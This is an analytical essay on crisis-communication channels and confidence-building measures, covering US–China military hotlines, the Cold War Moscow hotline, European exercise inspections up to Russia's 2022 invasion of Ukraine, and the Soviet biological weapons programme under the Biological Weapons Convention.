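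In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky interceptions of US aircraft by Chinese aircraft in about two years, more than in the whole previous decade. The dates make it hard to blame the suspended talks, because the two-year period began in autumn 2021, almost a year before China stopped the meetings. At that point the 2014 rules were in force and the two sides were still reviewing them.

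American officials later reported that dangerous interceptions fell sharply after the San Francisco summit. The decline began before the maritime talks resumed. Most likely, how aggressively Chinese pilots fly depends on what their superiors want, which in turn depends on politics. If so, the rules themselves do little to produce good behaviour.

The Pentagon's count has the same weaknesses as the US Navy's earlier one. A single interested party decided what was risky, and a total means little without the number of flights. China's military says that its pilots behave professionally and that the United States causes the danger by flying so often near China's coast. The Pentagon released photographs and video of some of the interceptions, so outsiders can judge those but not the rest.

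### How the Moscow hotline worked

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, one of Nikita Khrushchev's long messages took Washington nearly twelve hours to receive and decode. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct link to prevent such delays. It was a pair of teleprinters, not a red telephone, connected by a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language and the other translated. Text avoided the risk of an interpreter mishearing a leader in a hurry and gave the leader time to think before answering.

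Operators in Washington and Moscow took turns testing the line every hour, day and night. The Americans sent passages from books and other harmless text. The tests mattered because the cable could break, and a Finnish farmer is said to have once ploughed through it. Later agreements added satellite circuits and a fax machine.

By June 1967, operators had exchanged test messages over the hotline for almost four years, and all of them had arrived, but the tests could not reveal every fault. On 5 June, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent the first serious crisis message over the line. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, later recalled his surprise at learning that the line ended in the Pentagon. He had to have it extended to the White House so that President Lyndon Johnson could use it.

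Johnson and Kosygin exchanged about twenty messages in six days. The most useful may have come on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. US carriers were sending aircraft towards the ship, and Soviet commanders could have thought the planes were joining the war. Johnson told Kosygin where they were going and why, and Kosygin passed the explanation to Egypt. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not halt its advance into Syria. Johnson sent the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. A ceasefire took hold that day.

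The hotline delivered both the reassurance and the threat quickly and to the right person. Johnson had some reason to take the threat seriously, and he responded by moving ships.

The hotline played a smaller part in October 1973. Leonid Brezhnev used it on 23 October to complain to Richard Nixon that Israel was violating a new ceasefire. But he sent his most alarming message, in which he raised the possibility of sending Soviet troops alone, through the Soviet ambassador in Washington the next night. The White House responded by raising the alert level of American forces worldwide, without first explaining this to Moscow. Officials on both sides had several ways to talk by then, and the Americans wanted the alert itself to serve as the signal.

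### Calls that Beijing did not take

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane and crashed, killing the fighter's pilot, Wang Wei. The damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan without permission, and China held its crew of twenty-four for eleven days. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded American forces in the Pacific and knew senior Chinese officers personally. For hours, he and his staff could not get anyone with authority to take or return their calls. A hotline between the two presidents had existed since 1998, but neither appears to have used it.

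In 2008 the US and Chinese defence ministries opened their own hotline, the Defense Telephone Link. On 4 February 2023, soon after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina, US defence secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but China refused. Five days later, China's defence ministry said the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for a conversation.

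These failures had different causes. In 2001 Chinese officials may well have been unable to speak because their leaders had not yet decided what had happened or what to say about it. A senior fellow at the Asia Society told Semafor that Beijing has to approve everything the Chinese military says, at any level, so a hotline between regional commanders would help only a little. In 2023 Beijing decided within days not to talk. Its silence was a protest, so faster equipment would not have changed the outcome.

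The Carnegie Endowment lists the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 among the occasions when China suspended crisis channels. Earlier, in March 1969, as Soviet and Chinese troops fought over a river island, Soviet premier Kosygin tried to telephone Mao Zedong, but a Chinese operator insulted him and refused to connect the call.

China has taken some calls at tense moments, however. In October 2020 American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared a US attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, telephoned his Chinese counterpart to say that none was coming, and he called again in January 2021, two days after a crowd stormed the US Capitol. Milley later told the Senate that he had meant to calm the Chinese. It may matter that Beijing was the side that wanted reassurance both times.

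The text of the U.S.-China crisis arrangements makes it easy to refuse a call. An annex that the U.S. Department of Defense and China's defence ministry agreed in 2015 covers use of the Defense Telephone Link. If the link is unavailable, the two sides "should" consider insecure means of communication. Once a year they should review how many notifications they made and discuss the circumstances of all "proposed calls". That phrase fits a system in which one side asks for a call and the other decides whether to take it. The yearly review could have exposed refusals, but the annex provides for a public statement on the results only if both sides think it appropriate.

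### China's case against the lines

Chinese officials have explained their reluctance by comparing crisis channels to a seat belt for a driver who is already speeding. If American commanders believe that a phone call will contain any accident, they may send more aircraft closer to China. Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, argued in June 2023 at the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual defence conference in Singapore, that the way to prevent accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from China's waters and airspace.

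Suppose Arden flies 1,000 patrols a year off Belmar's coast, one in 1,000 ends in a collision, and one collision in ten leads to fighting. They can expect a fight about once every ten years. With a good hotline, only one collision in twenty leads to fighting. If Arden then doubles its patrols, collisions rise from one a year to two, and a fight is again likely about once every ten years. Arden has gained intelligence at no extra risk of war, while Belmar has lost more pilots and faces twice as many foreign patrols off its coast.

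The argument depends on how many more patrols Arden flies in response to the hotline. If it flew only 50 percent more, the hotline would still make fighting less likely, though collisions would increase. There is little evidence that real channels have led to increases on any such scale. American surveillance flights near China began long before the channels existed, and the United States continued them while the talks were suspended in 2022 and 2023. That is only a rough test, because Washington may have expected the talks to resume, and no public record shows how commanders would have acted without any channel.

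The other half of the argument is about leverage, where China's position is easier to understand. American pilots who worry about a collision might keep farther away. The economist Thomas Schelling described threats of this kind, in which a country deters its rival by creating a danger that neither fully controls. A government that relies on such a danger loses some leverage when it agrees to make encounters safer. But relying on it also risks the lives of the government's own pilots, as Wang Wei's death showed.

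Beijing does not reject hotlines in general. Shortly before the 2023 conference, Li oversaw the signing of an agreement with Singapore that included a secure telephone link between the two defence ministries, according to USIP's *Three Takeaways on U.S.-China Relations After the Shangri-La Summit*. Unlike the United States, Singapore does not fly surveillance missions along China's coast. Austin had hoped for a proper meeting with Li at the conference, but the two had only what The Express Tribune describes as a quick exchange at a dinner. Beijing cited American sanctions on Li as a reason for refusing to meet.

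### The memorandum of 2026

Military contact improved after Donald Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025. *US and China agree to set up direct military communication channels* (Associated Press) reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the two militaries would create new channels and said relations had "never been better". He and his counterpart, Admiral Dong Jun, were to meet again to settle the details, according to The Watch. At talks that December, the American side again asked for a wider range of contacts, according to a U.S. Department of War readout. In July 2026 a Pentagon official told guests at the Chinese embassy that Washington was repairing a "once broken" channel (Robson, 2026). At the same event China's ambassador listed four red lines, starting with Taiwan.

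At the September 2026 Washington summit that produced the AI incident channel, the United States and China also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, described the Chinese statement as one page long and light on details.

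The relevant working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Neither government's account of the meeting mentions the memorandum. The American account, summarised in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), describes discussion of additional channels and ways to communicate quickly. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *【双语】国防部：中美两国防务部门就各层级交流对话保持沟通协调* (2026), refers to carrying out the presidents' consensus and avoiding misjudgment.

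In mid-November, *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026), an article in a Russian magazine, relayed a Hong Kong newspaper's explanation for the delay. Unnamed sources said that disagreements inside the US administration were slowing the negotiations, which both sides hoped to finish before the Shenzhen summit that month. This account is second-hand and anonymous, but if true, it would reverse the usual pattern, in which Washington asks for a channel and Beijing hesitates. By early December, after the summit, neither government appeared to have announced a signing.

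The older arrangements continued in the meantime. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reports that the two militaries held their annual maritime safety meeting in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November and reviewed how the 2014 rules had worked over the year. A Chinese military expert quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) said that regular talks like these could reduce miscalculation and that emergency mechanisms could keep incidents from escalating, a view Chinese state media would probably not have printed in the autumn of 2022.

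Washington and Beijing already have a defence telephone line, written guidance for using it and a crisis working group set up in 2020. A new memorandum would probably add little unless it changed who answers calls and when. It might commit each side to take a call within a fixed number of hours after a collision, even if the person answering could only confirm that the message had arrived. Beijing could still break that commitment, but a fixed deadline would make the breach obvious.

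### Why Moscow and not Beijing?

Naval parity is a common explanation, though it doesn't explain much on its own. By 1972 the Soviet navy operated worldwide and could harass American ships as readily as they harassed Soviet ones, so both fleets gained from restraint. China's navy in 1998 stayed mostly near home. But China now has more warships than the United States, and risky interceptions surged in 2021, long after its navy had begun to catch up.

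Unequal exposure may explain more. American aircraft routinely patrol China's coast, while Chinese aircraft seldom come near California, so safety rules protect many more American missions than Chinese ones. That could change if China's forces operate more often off other countries' coasts, because they would then gain more from the rules they now resent. In 2014, for example, a Chinese surveillance ship watched an American-led naval exercise off Hawaii, and Washington accepted that it had a right to be there.

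McGuire offers a different explanation, shared fear. He argues that the Cuban crisis pushed Washington and Moscow into the hotline agreement, and that Chinese leaders have never had a similar experience. The timing supports him on the hotline, but less so on the naval agreement, which came almost ten years after the crisis and followed a run of collisions.

China had a nuclear scare too. In the autumn of 1969, its leaders feared a Soviet nuclear strike enough to disperse from Beijing. Kosygin and the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, met at Beijing's airport that September, and talks on the border followed. But Moscow and Beijing did not set up a leaders' hotline until 1998. Fear led to talks but not to a lasting emergency line, perhaps because each side still saw the other as a likely attacker.

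Others credit the navies themselves. Officers who had commanded ships negotiated the 1972 agreement and ran its reviews, and they shared a professional interest in not losing ships to foolish mistakes. The US–China crisis working group consists more of policy staff. A civilian Pentagon official and a senior colonel from the Chinese military's office for international cooperation led it in November 2026. But the maritime talks do involve naval officers, and China suspended those as well. Professional respect can make reviews more honest, but it can't stop political leaders from cancelling them.

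Of the possible explanations for naval conduct, the dispute over the law has the best evidence, because the Soviet case allows a comparison. Under the same agreement, the same two navies mostly avoided trouble in the open ocean, where they agreed that both had a right to be, but there were deliberate collisions off Crimea, where they disagreed about that right. The ramming stopped after Washington and Moscow settled the legal question. The end of the Cold War may also explain the change, but the pattern matches what has happened near China's coast.

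The Moscow and Beijing hotlines may have worked differently because of whom they reached. Moscow's teleprinter served the people who made the decisions, while the Defense Telephone Link reaches a Chinese defence minister who does not command the armed forces and needs permission to say anything important. Law can't explain the difference, since governments that disagree about maritime rights can still answer the telephone. Central control isn't a sufficient explanation either, because the Soviet system was also highly centralised. A line to Xi's own office would be better placed, but the presidential line went unused in 2001, so there is reason not to expect too much of it.

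With only two partners to compare, and with several of these conditions changing together, no explanation can be certain.

### The four questions

The Moscow hotline worked when Johnson needed it in 1967, after McNamara had the wiring fixed. The 1972 agreement worked in ordinary years but helped little in the tensest weeks of 1973. The lines to Beijing failed after the two best-known accidents, although Milley's calls show that contact between the militaries is possible. The 2014 rules are harder to judge because nobody knows how many collisions they prevented, but interceptions surged from 2021 despite them.

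It is less clear which of these channels reduced the danger. There is good evidence that the 1972 agreement did, for the reasons given above. The evidence for the hotline comes from a few episodes. The *Liberty* episode is the most persuasive, because Soviet commanders could see American aircraft taking off and needed an explanation within minutes. With China, interceptions seem to have followed the leaders' relationship more closely than the state of the talks.

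Some evidence suggests that Washington expected too much from its crisis channels with Beijing. War on the Rocks concludes that Americans should reset their expectations of how China uses crisis communication, which suggests that those expectations did not match the record. American officials have also repeatedly announced new channels, although the existing ones mostly failed for reasons that another agreement would not obviously fix. But officials may express enthusiasm in public out of courtesy to Beijing, and the internal assessments that would show what they believed remain secret.

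No public evidence suggests that either superpower relaxed its defences because of the 1972 agreement or the hotline. Both navies kept tracking each other's submarines, and in 1967 and 1973 American presidents moved ships or raised alerts while the hotline was open. The United States has also kept its patrols and defences in the Pacific, regardless of its hopes for cooperation with Beijing. So when Beijing did not answer American calls in 2001, the United States lost time and its crew was held for eleven days, but no American defence had depended on getting an answer.

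## Notifying and inspecting military exercises in Europe, 1975 to 2022

The naval rules worked partly because each crew could watch the other. A tank division training deep inside its own country is harder to watch, and it looks much the same whether it is rehearsing a war or about to start one. In the summer of 1968, Soviet troops came to Czechoslovakia for an exercise and were slow to leave, and that August the Soviet Union and its allies invaded. According to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which now looks after the rules, European governments wanted to stop either alliance from using large exercises as cover for a surprise attack. They began with a voluntary promise in 1975 and had a working inspection system by 1987. The system broke down in the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

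### A voluntary start

In August 1975, thirty-five states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, ended the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe by signing the Helsinki Final Act. Each promised to notify the others at least 21 days before any manoeuvre of more than 25,000 troops. Under the Act, this measure rested on "a voluntary basis". For the Soviet Union, it covered only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its European borders. A host could choose whether to invite foreign observers and what they would see, and no state had a right to inspect another's manoeuvres.

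In *East–West Confidence-Building* (1998), Darilek credits these measures to neutral countries, which resented being excluded from the arms talks between the two alliances. Neither superpower really welcomed the measures. Moscow in particular wanted to stay free to put military pressure on its own allies, as Zdzislaw Lachowski explained in a 2004 study for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

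Poland soon came under that pressure. In the spring of 1981, while a trade union movement was challenging the Polish government, four armies of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact exercised on Polish territory without giving notice, supposedly because they had fewer than 25,000 troops. That autumn Moscow announced another exercise, apparently of about 100,000 troops, but did not state its size and gave its location as an area roughly as large as Poland. Lachowski called the record of the Helsinki measures from 1975 to 1985 generally disappointing. The Warsaw Pact's notices were incomplete, and its invitations to observers mostly left out NATO countries.

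Even an honest and complete notice of an exercise could calm a neighbour who ought to have been worried, so a government planning a surprise attack would have been glad to send one. Darilek considers this a problem of false confidence that the Helsinki measures could not solve.

### Able Archer 83

In November 1983, NATO officers rehearsed how they would request and order the use of nuclear weapons, in an annual exercise called Able Archer. Tensions were already high because Soviet pilots had shot down a Korean airliner in September and new American missiles were about to arrive in Western Europe. An American air force general, Leonard Perroots, received warnings that Soviet forces had gone on high alert, and he chose not to raise the alert level in response.

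The Helsinki measures did not require NATO to give notice of Able Archer, because the requirement depended on the number of troops in the field. Able Archer was a command-post exercise, in which headquarters staff send each other messages and few soldiers move. Notice might not have helped, because the exercise took place every year and Soviet intelligence knew about it. Any fear in Moscow would have been that this time it was not just an exercise, and only an inspection or a very persuasive conversation could have eased that fear.

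Historians disagree about how much fear there was. Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021) reports that Oleg Gordievsky, a Soviet intelligence officer spying for Britain, supplied documents showing that Soviet officials saw the exercise as a prelude to attack. The CIA's leaders dismissed the scare as propaganda for more than a year, but President Ronald Reagan took it seriously. In 1990, after reviewing the secret evidence for the White House, an advisory board concluded that Washington might have unintentionally put relations on a hair trigger. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war*, which draws on a book by Nate Jones, suggests that Perroots's restraint may have prevented an accidental war.

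Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, uses archives from former Warsaw Pact countries to reject this account. The Soviet programme for spotting signs of a coming nuclear attack, which supposedly set off the panic, was nowhere near operational in 1983, and the Pact's own observers watched Able Archer calmly. Torigian (2021), in *H-Diplo Article Review 1024*, groups the scare with other famous Cold War stories that probably never happened, such as Nikita Khrushchev banging his shoe at the United Nations. Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017) reprints a letter that used a US Air Force report to correct a scholar who had dated the start of the exercise to 2 November, several days too early.

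Miles has the better evidence about the observers, but East European archives can't show what the ailing Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, believed. The alert doesn't settle the question either, since a cautious commander might order one without expecting an attack. Some Soviet units probably did prepare, but it seems much less likely that the leadership was close to striking first.

### Inspections that nobody could refuse

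Talks on stronger measures opened in Stockholm two months after Able Archer. Delegates argued for a year and a half over whether to adopt the general declarations Moscow wanted or the specific obligations NATO wanted. According to the history that accompanies the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986), a serious agreement looked possible only in late summer 1986, when the Soviet Union indicated that it would accept inspectors on its territory. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that NATO made concessions on the thresholds in the last days. The talks had to end by 19 September, so the delegates stopped the conference clock that evening and finished on the 22nd.

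| Document | Advance notice | Threshold for notice | Foreign observers | Inspection on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki 1975 | 21 days | More than 25,000 troops | If the host chose | None |
| Stockholm 1986 | 42 days | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | From 17,000 troops | Up to three a year in each country |
| Vienna 1992 | 42 days | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks | From 13,000 troops | Kept, with added visits to check data |

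The Stockholm rules also covered the whole European part of the Soviet Union, as far as the Ural Mountains. Each November, governments had to send one another a calendar of the coming year's exercises. They could not hold an exercise of more than 40,000 troops unless it was in the calendar, or one of more than 75,000 unless they had announced it two years ahead.

The OSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) sets out the inspection procedure. A government that doubted another's compliance named the area it wanted to inspect and gave its reasons. The other government had 24 hours to agree and had to let the inspectors into the country within 36 hours of the request. It could dispute the reasons, but this did not delay the visit. Up to four inspectors then had 48 hours to inspect the area from the ground, the air or both, with their own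 maps, cameras and binoculars. They sent their report to every participating government.

The host could keep inspectors out of sensitive sites and could refuse a second inspection by the same country in the same year. Three 48-hour visits added up to six days of inspection a year, and the Soviet territory to be covered ran from Poland to the Urals. Darilek thought the limit might be too low to prevent a surprise attack. But the inspecting government chose the time and place, so an attacker could not predict when or where inspectors would come.

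Darilek writes that an attacker under these rules had to either admit inspectors and risk exposure or refuse them and warn its victim. Accepting inspection was therefore a signal that an attacker could not send without risk.

Two exceptions weakened the rules. A government had to count only troops exercising "under a single operational command". It also did not have to give advance notice of an alert that surprised the troops themselves, and had to invite observers only if the alert lasted more than 72 hours. Armies had a sensible reason for wanting the second exception, because a readiness test is not much use if it is announced six weeks ahead.

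### What the inspectors found

American officers carried out the first inspection on Soviet soil near Minsk in August 1987, and British officers inspected a joint Soviet and East German exercise the next month. SIPRI (1988) reported that the new measures had worked well all year. Western observers wanted better treatment at an exercise in Czechoslovakia in February, and Eastern ones complained in April that NATO countries had reported exercises late. By the autumn, Eastern observers were describing conditions at British and Franco-German exercises as excellent.

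In April 1988, a British defence minister told Parliament that there had been nine inspections, none of which had found evidence of a violation (Hansard, 1988). The Soviet Union had inspected three NATO exercises and East Germany one, while the United States had inspected three Warsaw Pact exercises and Britain two. Schärli, who took part in the Stockholm negotiations, later looked at the reports from 18 inspections and found a general will to comply, although he had heard rumours that some hosts and visitors did not always keep to the spirit of the rules.

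The visits soon became unremarkable. In August 1988 four West German officers spent three days inspecting Soviet and East German troops, according to ADN (1988), East Germany's news agency. By December 1990 a British minister was calling such inspections "routine" in a reply in Hansard (1990). Russian officers inspected a brigade of British marines in Scotland in March 1994, and Hansard (1997) also lists seven visits to British bases under the later rules.

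The participants learned more about each other's honesty than about secret plans. Darilek points out that neighbours would usually have discovered the exercises through their own intelligence. This made the notices more useful, because a government could check them against what it already knew. Several years of accurate notices and inspections that found no violations gave it evidence that a rival's military reports were reliable.

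But the evidence came from years when the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted better relations and had no plan to attack anyone. SIPRI called the Stockholm rules "fair weather" measures, which placed tolerable limits on armies that were not preparing for aggression. The rules also did not end the Cold War. Darilek judged that the large cuts in European forces after 1990 owed far more to the political revolutions in the East than to notices and inspections.

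For a while, the governments kept strengthening the system through a series of Vienna Documents. The 1990 version introduced a yearly exchange of data on forces and budgets, and a right to demand an explanation of unusual military activity. It also let members of the same alliance inspect each other, which the Soviet Union's allies had requested. The 1992 version lowered the thresholds. SIPRI found that the process had lost momentum by 1999, and according to the OSCE, the 2011 version mostly improved procedures for visits and inspections. The 2011 version also kept the exception for surprise alerts.

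### Staying under the threshold

On 26 February 2014 Vladimir Putin ordered an unannounced exercise of about 150,000 troops in western and central Russia. The next day Russian soldiers without insignia seized the parliament building in Crimea. The Vienna Document did not require advance notice of a surprise drill, however large.

Russia used the other exception for its biggest planned exercise, Zapad, which it holds every four years with Belarus. In 2017 it declared 12,700 participants, just below the 13,000 at which it would have had to invite observers. Western experts put the number of Russian troops at 65,000 to 70,000, according to ERR News' *Is Zapad 2021 any different from Zapad 2017?* (2021). RUSI's *Zapad-2017* (2017) concluded that Moscow was almost certainly understating the number of participants.

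In 2021 the Russian defence ministry announced that up to 200,000 people would take part in Zapad. But it maintained that the rules for observers did not apply because fewer than 6,400 troops in Russia would be under any single operational command, The Moscow Times (2021) reported. Belarus announced about 12,800 participants on its territory but counted only about 6,300 of them under the Vienna Document, according to its state news agency, BelTA (2021). NATO said it had received no invitation to send observers.

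*The Zapad-2021 exercises* (2021), from the Polish research centre OSW, multiplied Russia's figure of 6,400 troops by the 15 training grounds in use. The result, 96,000, was still less than half the announced total. Russia's chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, then said that 20,000 troops had exercised at a single ground, Mulino, on 13 September. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Exercise Zapad 2017 Versus Zapad 2021* noted that this alone was above the threshold for observers. Unless the troops at Mulino were under several separate commands, Russia had broken the rule even by its own interpretation.

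### The last weeks before the invasion

Russia stopped accepting visits under the Vienna Document in early January 2022. Citing the pandemic, it refused a Latvian inspection planned for later that month in the Bryansk and Smolensk regions. Wikipedia's *Vienna Document* quotes Latvia's defence minister, Artis Pabriks, who called this "a poor excuse" and said it raised suspicions that Russia was hiding something. Latvian officials noted that the pandemic hadn't stopped the exercise.

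On 10 February the three Baltic states asked Belarus to explain a large joint exercise with Russia. The next day Ukraine used the same procedure to ask Russia about the purpose, location and end date of its activities near Ukraine's borders, and about the units and equipment involved. Russia had 48 hours to answer, according to the Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Triggers Risk Reduction Measure Through OSCE*.

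The deadline passed without a reply. Ukrinform's *Ukraine requests OSCE meeting over Russia's military build-up* reports that Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, then asked for a meeting with Russia and all the other participating states. Russia eventually sent a letter, but Ukraine rejected it as late and lacking in substance, according to Suspilne, the Ukrainian public broadcaster. Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum* reports that the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, announced Russia's refusal on 15 February. Ukraine's delegation told the OSCE that Russia stayed away from the meeting on 16 February and from a second one on the 18th. Russia invaded Ukraine on the 24th.

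Compliance with the Vienna Document has not recovered. In March 2023 Russia confirmed that it had stopped supplying data on its forces, after accusing 29 other countries of withholding notifications, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023).

### Did the measures fail, or did their breach give warning?

SIPRI argued in 2023 that such measures cannot stop a government that has decided on war, but that the Vienna Document did serve as an early-warning mechanism in February 2022. The first claim is hard to dispute. Rules that reduce misunderstanding could do little to help Ukraine, because it already understood well what the troops on its border might do.

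But the European governments had also aimed to stop exercises from serving as cover for an attack, and they failed. Russian troops in Belarus for the joint exercise were due to finish on 20 February, but they stayed and joined the advance on Kyiv four days later.

A refusal to admit inspectors is a strong early warning only if peaceful states rarely refuse. Suppose Arden thinks there is a one in ten chance that Belmar will attack this year, and that a Belmar about to attack would refuse inspectors nine times in ten. If a peaceful Belmar refuses only one time in twenty, a refusal raises the chance of an attack to about two in three. If a peaceful Belmar habitually refuses six times in ten, a refusal raises it only to about one in seven.

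Russia had a habit of evading these procedures. Ukraine had used the same procedure during an earlier build-up in April 2021, and Russia ignored the recommendations that followed, according to Ukrinform's *Russia demonstrates total disregard for OSCE principles*. Russia did not invade that spring, nor had it attacked anyone after avoiding proper observation of its Zapad exercise in 2017. Other governments could therefore infer fairly little from its silence alone in February 2022. They learned much more from satellite pictures of the troops, and the United States had been warning of an invasion since late 2021.

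The procedure did put Russia's refusal on record. Countries without spy satellites could ask a precise question in front of more than fifty governments, and nobody had to reveal secret sources to show that Russia would not answer. This probably helped Ukraine diplomatically, but it did not serve as a warning.

There is no public evidence that the Vienna Document reassured any government in 2022. Latvia became more suspicious when Russia turned its inspectors away. When Russia announced that some units were going home, Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, replied, "We need transparency and facts." Some governments misjudged the danger, but apparently for other reasons. France's most senior military officer, Thierry Burkhard, said afterwards that French intelligence had expected the huge losses involved in conquering Ukraine to deter Moscow. That judgement misread Russia's calculations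 but did not rely on any Russian promise.

Gradual complacency is harder to rule out. In *Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control*, von Arx (2012) still credited the European agreements with creating "a culture of openness and transparency between states". West European armies had shrunk a great deal by then, mostly because the Soviet Union had collapsed, but years of orderly inspections may have made the cuts feel safer. After Russia seized Crimea, NATO stationed troops in Poland and the Baltic states while the Vienna Document was still in force, so by then NATO members were not relying on notices alone.

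### Studies of many rivalries

One region's history can't show whether confidence-building measures generally reduce conflict, so some political scientists have compiled data on many rivalries. The University of Tübingen's *Dataset on Confidence-Building Measures* covers 303 treaties and international organisations and scores each on how effective it should be. It records which of them applied to each pair of rival states in each year from 1945 to 2006. The university's *CBM Dataset Manual* includes only reciprocal measures and counts 125 rivalries and 5,959 yearly observations. Researchers can use these data to test whether pairs with stronger measures fight less often.

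Rivals choose when to sign, which makes an agreement's effect hard to measure. Suppose there are 100 pairs of rivals. Half are already getting along better and have a 2 percent chance of fighting in a given year, while the other half are hostile and have a 10 percent chance. If 40 of the friendlier pairs and 10 of the hostile ones sign an agreement that has no effect, the signatories will fight at a rate of 3.6 percent a year and the others at 8.4 percent. The agreement will appear to have cut the risk by more than half.

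The bias can also make the measures look less effective than they are. If rivals often sign after a scare, as Washington and Moscow did with their hotline, the measures will be concentrated among the most dangerous pairs. Statistical controls help only if researchers can measure how hostile each pair was before it signed.

Any study that uses such data has two further problems. A score for expected effectiveness describes a treaty's design, and a well-designed treaty may go unused. The 5,959 observations also contain much less information than the same number of independent cases would, because they follow the same 125 rivalries for an average of about 48 years each, and a single text such as the Stockholm document applies to many pairs of states at once.

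Virginia Page Fortna dealt with selection more directly in a 2003 study of ceasefires after wars between states. She controlled for conditions that make peace easier or harder, such as how decisively one side had won and how deadly the war had been, and found that peace still tended to last longer under stronger agreements. The features that mattered included demilitarised zones, peacekeepers and joint commissions for settling disputes. This is the best statistical reason to think that the content of an agreement matters, but it concerns armies that had just stopped fighting, and these features do more than notify a neighbour about an exercise.

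*Is security still the chiefest enemy?* (2024) finds that military exercises remained a source of conflict between the two alliances during the Cold War despite the measures. Darilek credits the measures with surviving the early 1980s, when most other arms talks stalled, and with keeping a channel open until relations improved. He also thinks political change usually came first and made the stronger rules possible, which makes the rules' separate effect difficult to measure.

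## The Biological Weapons Convention and the hidden Soviet programme

Satellites could see Russian troops gathering around Ukraine whether or not Moscow reported them to the OSCE, but a germ weapons programme can be hidden in an ordinary-looking vaccine factory. In April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such programmes but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union then built the largest one in history. Critics of agreements with rivals, including the R Street Institute, cite this as a warning. The Soviet Union certainly cheated, but it is less clear that the treaty led other governments to relax their vigilance.

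### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. It also bans weapons designed to deliver them. The ban on using germs in war comes from the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

Under this wording, a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, and an outsider may be unable to tell which it is doing. The convention does not ban research. Britain's draft had banned it and provided for on-site verification, but according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the text that Washington and Moscow negotiated left out both.

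American officials doubted that Moscow would accept inspectors, and the chief US negotiator, James Leonard, called the resulting treaty a "gentleman's agreement" (Cross, 2021). A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The United States could be relaxed about this because it was already giving up its own germ weapons. President Nixon had ended the country's offensive programme in November 1969, and it destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Britain had also given up its programme.

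### Biopreparat

The Soviet programme began in 1928. Leitenberg writes that the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the convention. Soon afterwards the leadership created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made medicines and veterinary products as cover for weapons work.

Smithson, who interviewed more than a hundred of the programme's scientists, writes in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* that the whole programme employed about 65,000 people at 40 to 50 facilities at its height. About 30,000 of them worked for Biopreparat. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear Blindness*, reaches a similar total but gives Biopreparat a larger share. Leitenberg writes that by 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents with systems to deliver them, and its reserve factories could have made thousands of tons within a year of an order. Soviet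 scientists had also engineered strains of plague and anthrax that resisted antibiotics.

Experts disagree about how far these weapons could reach. Davis and Smithson describe long-range missiles armed with plague or smallpox. Leitenberg found no evidence of such warheads and thinks the programme relied on bombers that could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska. Leitenberg's account seems safer to rely on, because Smithson draws heavily on Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, and she notes that the CIA and the Pentagon thought he exaggerated how much the Soviet Union produced.

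The expansion had domestic causes as well as military ones. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) attributes much of it to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who feared that Soviet biology was falling behind. Ovchinnikov apparently concluded that the leadership would pay for genetic engineering only if it might lead to weapons.

Soviet officials also seem to have doubted that Nixon meant what he said. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme was continuing, and senior officers could suspect that it had moved into companies and universities. Nixon had made a real sacrifice, but he had no way to prove the work had stopped everywhere.

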